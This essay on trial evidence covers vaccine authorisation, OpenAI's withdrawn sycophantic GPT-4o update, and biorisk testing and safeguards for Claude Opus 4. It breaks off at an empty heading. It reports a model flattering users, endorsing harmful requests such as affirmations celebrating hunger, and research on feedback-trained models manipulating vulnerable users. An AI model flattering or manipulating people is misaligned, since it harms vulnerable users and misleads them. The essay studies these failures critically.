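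Any trial can fail to detect a side effect that is rare enough, and how rare depends on the number of participants. If a side effect affects each person with probability p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if none of the n people has the side effect, the 95% upper confidence limit for its true rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

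| Vaccinated participants | Number | Highest rate compatible with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the vaccine | 21,720 | 1 in 7,240 |
| The FDA's main safety group | 18,801 | 1 in 6,267 |
| Those in that group followed for at least eight weeks | About 9,500 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Those in that group aged 16 or 17 | 138 | 1 in 46 |

A reaction that affects 1 person in 10,000 could therefore have been absent from the trial, yet it would affect 10,000 people if 100 million were vaccinated. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* cites a journal editorial that asked whether unexpected problems would appear once many more than 20,000 people had received the vaccine.

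The rule applies only when there are no cases. When a few occur, researchers must work out whether the vaccine caused them. Four people in the vaccine group and none in the placebo group developed Bell's palsy, a usually temporary facial weakness. If the vaccine had no effect, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four cases falling in the vaccine group. The FDA noted that four cases were no more than it would expect in the general population and asked for further monitoring.

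### The terms of the authorisation

American law lets the FDA authorise an unapproved product in an emergency on four conditions:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

"May be effective" is a low standard, and the FDA set a higher one for COVID-19 vaccines because millions of healthy people would take them. It wanted at least one phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results, an efficacy of at least 50%, and a confidence interval for efficacy with a lower bound above 30%.

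The FDA also wanted a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose. Side effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and the FDA considered two months the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection was more than short-lived. Krause and Gruber (2020) argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that confidence in any vaccine authorised this way would depend on such criteria. Gruber later signed the FDA's review of the Pfizer vaccine.

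The agency published these criteria in early October, before anyone had seen the efficacy results. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes reports that the White House had blocked stricter guidance. According to GBH (2020), the FDA also asked for at least five severe cases in the placebo group, and the requirements made authorisation before the presidential election unlikely.

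On 10 December, the FDA's outside advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised it the next day with the same age limit. Pfizer had not asked to include younger children, because it had data on only 100 of them.

The FDA required Pfizer and vaccination providers to report serious illnesses after vaccination, whether or not they thought the vaccine was responsible, and required Pfizer to review the safety data every month. Vaccinated people could also sign up to answer regular health questions by text message. These reports can't show by themselves that the vaccine caused an illness, since some people would have fallen ill anyway. Pfizer therefore planned three 30-month studies: one of 20,000 health workers, one of military personnel and their families, and one of veterans. The last two would include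 comparison groups.

### What monitoring found

Britain cleared the vaccine on 2 December, as Fortune's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is first to win U.S. approval* (2020) reports, and two people there had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, before the United States authorised the vaccine. Both had a history of such reactions, and both recovered. The FDA required vaccination sites to have treatment ready and told people with a known severe allergy to any ingredient not to take the vaccine.

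Later American monitoring found roughly 5 to 11 cases of anaphylaxis per million doses. Even at the higher rate, the 42,000 or so doses given in the trial would have produced about half a case on average.

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, took longer to find. By June 2021, monitoring had linked it to the vaccine, mostly in teenage boys and young men in the days after the second dose. Boys of 16 and 17 had the highest reported rate, about one case per 10,000 second doses. Most patients recovered quickly. If half of the 138 vaccinated 16- and 17-year-olds in the FDA's main safety group were boys, the chance that any of those boys would develop myocarditis was under 1%.

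Protection also faded. The trial's six-month results, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), put efficacy at 91.3% overall and 96.7% against severe disease, with overall efficacy declining gradually. Estimates from ordinary use varied much more. *Durability of Protection Post–Primary COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States* found that protection against infection fell from 88% in the first month to 71% after six months or more. A study in Qatar, summarised in *A quick scoping review of the first year of vaccination*, found that it fell from 77.5% to about 20% after five to seven months, but that protection against hospital admission and death hardly changed over six months.

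American health agencies changed their advice as this evidence arrived:

- In May 2021, the FDA extended the authorisation to ages 12 to 15. According to the FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Frequently Asked Questions*, none of 1,005 vaccinated children had caught COVID-19, compared with 16 of 978 on placebo.
- In June 2021, it added a warning about myocarditis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later suggested a gap of eight weeks between doses for some people, especially young men.
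- In August 2021, the CDC recommended vaccination in pregnancy, and the FDA gave the vaccine full approval for people of 16 and over.
- From September 2021, the FDA authorised booster doses, first for older people and others at high risk.
- In August 2025, it limited that season's version to people of 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk.

### The case for waiting

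Several of the FDA's advisers thought the trial had measured the wrong things or too few of them. A sore throat with a positive test counted as a case, and there were too few severe cases to draw firm conclusions about them. Advisers also wanted data on infection without symptoms, and some stressed long-term safety because the technology was new.

On severe disease, the FDA answered that it knew of no vaccine that worked against mild disease but not severe disease. The trial's data also suggested that the vaccine prevented severe disease. Nine of the ten severe cases were in the placebo group, and a split at least that favourable to the vaccine would have occurred only about 1% of the time if the vaccine had made no difference. On transmission, the FDA said only that the vaccine might reduce the spread and that this needed more study.

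Another objection concerns 3,410 participants who had symptoms of COVID-19 but no positive test, 1,594 in the vaccine group and 1,816 in the placebo group. Adding them to the confirmed cases would cut efficacy from 95% to about 19%. But coughs and fevers have many other infectious causes, which nobody would expect this vaccine to prevent. And if the tests had missed the same share of true cases in both groups, efficacy would still be 95%.

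As in the MDMA trials, participants could often guess what they had received, because most vaccinated people had a sore arm and many felt tired. Some may have ignored a mild cough instead of reporting it. But the vaccine group reported unconfirmed cases only 12% less often than the placebo group. Some of those reports were probably side effects of the vaccine, but leaving out the week after each injection raises the gap only to 22%. Underreporting might have inflated efficacy slightly, but it can't explain a 95% difference.

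The best argument against waiting was that many people would fall ill in the meantime. By the end of November 2020, the United States had recorded more than 13 million cases and 260,000 deaths. Fink (2020) told the advisers in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines* that cases, hospital admissions and deaths had all risen since October.

At the rates seen in the trial, vaccination prevented about 69 cases a year for every 1,000 people. A two-month delay would therefore have meant about 11,500 more cases for each million people who could otherwise have been protected. About 2% of recorded American cases had ended in death, but many mild cases went unrecorded. If the true fatality rate was 0.5%, the delay would have led to nearly 60 more deaths per million people, with a higher rate among older people.

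The trial vaccinated 19,000 people, so by the rule of three it could not rule out an unseen side effect that struck 160 people per million. If such an effect existed and was always fatal, vaccination could have killed more people than delaying authorisation. The FDA had to rely on past experience with vaccines to judge this very unlikely. Following the same people for longer could have revealed slow side effects, but would have done little to reveal rare ones.

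### The end of the placebo group

Pfizer had planned to follow both groups for two years, but once the vaccine was available, people on placebo had a strong reason to want it. At the trial's case rates, keeping all 21,728 of them unvaccinated for another year would have led to about 1,500 avoidable cases.

The FDA had said that an authorisation was not in itself a reason to stop the comparison with placebo or to offer everyone the vaccine. Pfizer proposed to let participants find out on request which injection they had received once they became eligible for vaccination, and to offer the vaccine to everyone still on placebo after six months. It told the advisers that the trial could lose 20% of its placebo follow-up and still have adequate statistical power. Others pointed out that the losses would not be random, because older people and health workers would become eligible first. According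 to 2 Minute Medicine, the placebo recipients had been vaccinated by the time the six-month results appeared, ending the controlled comparison.

Dean Follmann, a statistician at the National Institutes of Health, had proposed a way to save part of the comparison between the vaccine and placebo groups. In a second course of injections, people who had first received placebo would get the vaccine and everyone else would get placebo, without anyone learning the order. If protection faded, the people vaccinated earlier would catch COVID-19 more often than those vaccinated later. Pfizer said it had considered this design but that the extra visits and new consent forms would be difficult to arrange. The design would have given better evidence on waning, but not on late side effects, because no unvaccinated group would have remained.

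Researchers therefore had to study longer-term protection mostly by comparing people who had chosen vaccination with people who had not, which introduces the same healthy-user bias as in the early hormone studies. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because as more unvaccinated people catch the virus and gain some immunity, the vaccine appears to weaken even if its protection hasn't changed. This makes a figure such as Qatar's 20% hard to interpret.

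### What the FDA knew, and what it learned later

In December 2020, the vaccine's measured effect was large enough to leave a wide margin for error. The FDA had asked for the lower bound of the confidence interval for efficacy to be above 30%, and in the trial it was 90%. If the vaccine had worked only half as well outside the trial, it would still have prevented almost half of cases among vaccinated people in a worsening epidemic. The FDA had also published its criteria in advance, which made them harder to relax under political pressure. It could act on what the monitoring found, for example by adding a warning or withdrawing the authorisation, although it could not undo injections already given.

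The decision was weakest for 16- and 17-year-olds. The trial had recorded only one case of COVID-19 in that age group, so the FDA reasoned that the vaccine should work much as it did in young adults. Some advisers objected, while others thought the benefits would outweigh any theoretical risk and that including teenagers would help start trials in children. The FDA could have set the minimum age at 18 and lost little benefit, since older people had more to gain from the first doses. Teenage boys later proved to have the highest risk of myocarditis after vaccination, but the evidence for including them was already weak when the FDA made its decision.

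The FDA could not have known that protection against severe disease would last much longer than protection against infection, or that myocarditis would be the most important rare side effect and usually mild. These later findings make the authorisation look better, but they can't be part of its justification. They also don't show that two months of follow-up would be enough for a product whose harms develop slowly.

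## Good test scores and a bad release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pfizer's trial measured what the vaccine was meant to prevent, whereas OpenAI's user test of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 measured mainly whether people liked the new version. They did, but OpenAI withdrew the update within a week of releasing it.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was the default model. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI explained what went wrong with the April update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

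### Approval as a training signal

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model may praise a poor plan or abandon a correct answer because the user objects.

Part of the explanation is how companies train chatbots. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe.

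The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them.

An invented example shows how the weight on user approval can change a model. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66, but at 50% the flattering answer does, by 0.75 to 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher whenever approval's share is above 40%, so a modest change in the weights can turn a candid model into a flattering one.

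OpenAI gave a similar explanation in what it called an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

User ratings probably amplified sycophancy that was already there. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But those developers used prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the findings are weak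 evidence of how much sycophancy a strong signal from ChatGPT's own users could add.

### Three good results and one complaint

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
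| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users preferred it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the rival developer Anthropic built a sycophancy test in 2022.

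The expert testers were experienced model designers who talked to each new version, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI wrote that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a formal test finding.

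OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release the update.

### Less than a week in public

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More worryingly, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

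By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, from March, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", but OpenAI wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Users didn't get a default model that validated them less until GPT-5 in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was public for only a few days, so it can't be mainly to blame for these cases. They suggest that the less obvious sycophancy of other versions may have done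 more damage, though we can't tell from a list of cases how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

### What the A/B tests measured

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product while others keep the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. If users are assigned at random, the test is a randomised trial. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

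In some respects, these tests were much closer to their target setting than the medical trials were, because the participants were ChatGPT users asking their own questions in the product OpenAI was about to change. But the tests were short and measured only whether people liked the answers and came back, not whether the answers later led them to make worse decisions.

The MDMA trials raised the worry that patients' expectations had biased their reports. OpenAI's users could report their approval accurately and still mislead the company, because approval is a poor measure of whether an answer helped them. This was a problem of construct validity, so testing more users would not have fixed it. The public complaints don't prove that the A/B tests were wrong about approval, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and the average user may have still liked HH.

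Daily use is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company tracks whether people come back as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but people may also come back because they have become dependent on it.

Averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate, a test group of 10,000 would contain about 14 such people instead of 7, too few to affect an average rating even if all of them disliked it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found, in an experiment with simulated users, that models trained on user feedback could learn to manipulate vulnerable users even when they were only 2% of the total. The models behaved appropriately with everyone else, so the average user would not have seen a problem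 to report.

### People prefer answers that mislead them

Later experiments support the idea that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its answers as better, by 9% according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The study measured intentions after a single conversation, so it doesn't show what people went on to do.

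Evidence from ordinary use fits this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed value judgements or personal decisions to the model. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its judgements in ways they often came to regret, but above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better answer.

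*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, each given different instructions. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions with one version. Every version was also tested on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
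| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

People rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions. An approval test could therefore give candid answers lower scores but fail to distinguish ordinary sycophancy from an extreme form. It isn't clear that people disliked the disagreement itself, because the accurate version may also have been less warm, and the study did not vary warmth separately.

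### Should the testers have prevailed?

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". But both made these judgements after the testers had turned out to be right, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often testers raise concerns that prove unfounded. If HH had been harmless, few people outside the company would have heard that anyone objected.

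Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 but also to 27 of the 90 good ones. Only 8 of their 35 objections would be correct, so an update they objected to would have a 23% chance of a serious fault. Whether that should stop a release depends on the decision threshold. If a bad update does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold is 10%, and OpenAI should hold the update back even though most objections are false alarms. If a bad update does only twice as much harm, the threshold is 33%, and OpenAI should release it.

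The good scores should lower that 23% only if a faulty model would have been less likely than a sound one to get them. They gave almost no reassurance about sycophancy, because the offline tests did not measure it and a flattering model would probably do well on users' ratings. OpenAI could have known this in April 2025, since Mrinank Sharma and others had linked human feedback to sycophancy in research published in 2023.

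How much this counts against OpenAI depends on what the testers told the people who decided to release the update. If the testers described excessive validation, the A/B results gave no reason to dismiss their concern. If they said only that the tone felt odd, the company had much less evidence of sycophancy, and blaming it for missing the problem relies more on hindsight.

OpenAI would have done better to ask the testers what felt wrong, collect examples and check whether HH praised bad ideas more often than the previous version did, instead of choosing between the scores and the testers' impressions. This would probably have briefly delayed a personality update that nobody urgently needed. Releasing first and relying on the ability to reverse the update within about a day protects users only from faults that they notice and complain about, and the March version had stayed in use for weeks.

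### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release because of testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and to let volunteers try some versions early. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic than most users, and long-term satisfaction still measures approval. The commitment to act on testers' impressions deals most directly with what happened in April. OpenAI could record every objection and its outcome to learn how much weight testers' impressions deserve.

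A sycophancy test can also be narrow. Some benchmarks measure whether a model adopts a user's opinions, others whether it abandons correct answers, and others whether it approves of a user's behaviour. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one that tracks how quickly a model gives in to the user over a long conversation. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of answers. But when the researchers described the same quarrel from each side, the strongly sycophantic version cleared both parties of blame in 63% of cases, compared with 41% for the mild one.

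Scores also depend on how testers phrase the prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. It also warns that researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers without checking whether people would agree.

OpenAI also still had a commercial reason to seek users' approval. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

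## From written tests to the laboratory: AI help with biology and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4

OpenAI learned from user complaints within days that its tests of the April update had missed something. If a developer wrongly decides that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, the first sign of the mistake could be an attack. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as giving the model exam questions, asking people to write plans with its help, or having novices do harmless tasks in a laboratory. Laboratory work comes closest to what an attacker would have to do, but it is also the slowest and most expensive to study.

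When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had results from many written tests but almost no laboratory evidence. It gave the model stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it had not established that the model needed them. Nine months later, two groups of researchers published experiments relevant to that decision.

### Exam questions for a model

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the capability threshold at which a model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. A model reaches this threshold if it could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic scientific or technical education. All earlier Claude models had the baseline protections, ASL-2.

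Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes two kinds of test. A dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is hard enough that passing it suggests the model has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests usually need human participants, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
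|---|---|---|
| Questions on solving problems in virology | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above it |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | 27 answered at least as well as experts | 17 |
| First long task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% |

These results were mixed. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions, so that test could no longer rule out the danger. Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, but Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. On one of the two long tasks, Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling the danger in. Anthropic said both long tasks had increased its concern, but it did not treat them as conclusive.

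In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests. They argue that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to someone doing it, but one that can may still be no help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask or can't put the answer into practice.

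Some tests are also less relevant to the danger than they seem. In one common benchmark, the testers insert errors into published laboratory instructions and ask the model to find them. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could just read the correct published version.

### Two days to write a plan

The uplift trial tested the threshold more directly because it involved people. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

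| Group | Average score | Multiple of the internet group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

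That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 63/22.5, or 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have caused that change. The system card gives the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups as plus or minus 13 points, so the data could not reliably distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8. Its description of the trial also doesn't mention assigning participants to groups at random. Without random assignment, some of the difference could come from who was in each group.

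The upper limit is harder to defend. Ho and Berg noticed that five times a score of 25% is 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Even perfect plans would then have scored only four times as high, so the trial could have shown that the risk was acceptable but not that it met the company's own standard for significant danger. The system card does not give the scale's range or the grading criteria.

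The trial's outcome was also narrow. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error, and nobody had to carry out a plan. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker stand-ins for real situations, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

### Safeguards without proof

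Anthropic's policy requires the higher protections unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below a threshold to be safe under the lower standard. The company had not determined this for Opus 4, so it released the model under the higher standard, ASL-3, as a precaution. It said it might return to the lower standard if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

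The new protections included separate AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying out a file as large as Opus 4 would take a long time. Anthropic expected the blocking system to stop some legitimate questions and require moderately more computing. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

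These drawbacks are small compared with the harm from helping someone start an epidemic, so even a low probability of that harm is enough to justify adding the safeguards. Ho and Berg similarly found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought the possibility plausible enough that the precaution was largely justified.

The trial may have influenced the decision less than it seems. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not found them necessary by then. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. It might therefore have made the same decision if Opus 4 had scored somewhat lower.

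The same trial did help justify a less cautious decision about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day under ASL-2. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 was well below 2.8, and Deloitte's testers found that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic acknowledged that the trial's participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the decision. A small trial of a probably weaker version is poor evidence for leaving safeguards off, even if the other tests made the decision reasonable.

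Outsiders can't check much of this. Ho and Berg accept that developers should keep some details secret to avoid helping attackers, but they doubt that this concern explains every omission, such as leaving out the range of possible scores. They also point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates work. Anthropic at least published more than its competitors. A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute lists a human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

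Sceptics have a more basic objection, that written tests leave out what makes biological weapons hard to produce. The obstacles include getting access to a well-equipped laboratory and acquiring *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. Ho and Berg think some sceptics overstate the importance of hands-on skill, but they agree that only laboratory trials are likely to answer the objection.

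### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported how novices performed on computer-based biology tasks with and without AI. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of difficult problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. They got about 5% of answers right with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had AI models.

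The paper's abstract describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%. The results section indicates that 4.16 is an odds ratio, where it gives the 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 5% accuracy the odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or 18%. The improvement is still large, but readers who take 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies will expect about 21%.

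Much of the evidence comes from very few people. Ten participants without scientific training answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, and most of them did one long coding task each. Alternating is a sensible way to account for differences in ability, but ten people can't represent everyone who might misuse a model.

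The novices also had a time advantage in the comparison with experts. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 28% and experts with only the internet scored 22%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

AI did not help on the longest task, where participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the advantage from AI disappeared because they had given both groups the most important research paper, which left less for the models to find. Novices also got less out of the models than they could have. On one set of questions about laboratory techniques, models working alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using them.

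According to the abstract, most participants also had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards. The evidence is that 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of such difficulty in their comments, which is weaker than if they had said it was easy. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the finding is of little use in judging that model's new safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

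Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants, some of whom had Claude while the rest had only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but even the internet group did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which suggested that a lack of practical skill might stop fewer people than sceptics believed. Anthropic then helped pay for a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

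That study appears to be the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which lists the forum among its funders. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

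The researchers set five tasks, all with harmless materials. The main outcome was whether participants finished the three core tasks, which together stood in for producing a virus. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the systems that block dangerous requests, so those systems can't explain a poor result.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
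| Rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in the main outcome was far from statistically significant. The cell-growing task came closer to significance, and participants with AI finished it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that task showed a significant difference, 79.7% against 62.5%, but the researchers did not adjust for making several comparisons.

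Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. On one of the core tasks, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little basis for spotting the mistakes. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. By the end, participants with AI thought it had helped them less than they did in the second week, while those without it expected more from it than before.

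### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would seldom produce. A trial may not find one because AI had no effect, or because the trial was too small to detect the effect. With nine successes among 153 people, this trial could detect only a very large effect on the main outcome. If two more people with AI had finished the core tasks, their group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

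The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering novices and with it more than doubling the number who succeed.

Statisticians call a trial's chance of detecting a real effect its *power*. Hong and colleagues designed their trial to have 90% power, assuming much higher success rates than they saw. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For 80% power, they would have needed roughly 315 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

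Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Combining the tasks uses far more of the data, and a modest benefit is probably the best single guess. But the researchers added this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

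The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. It still suggests that AI helped people get started, and that more of them might have finished with more time.

### What the laboratory trial left out

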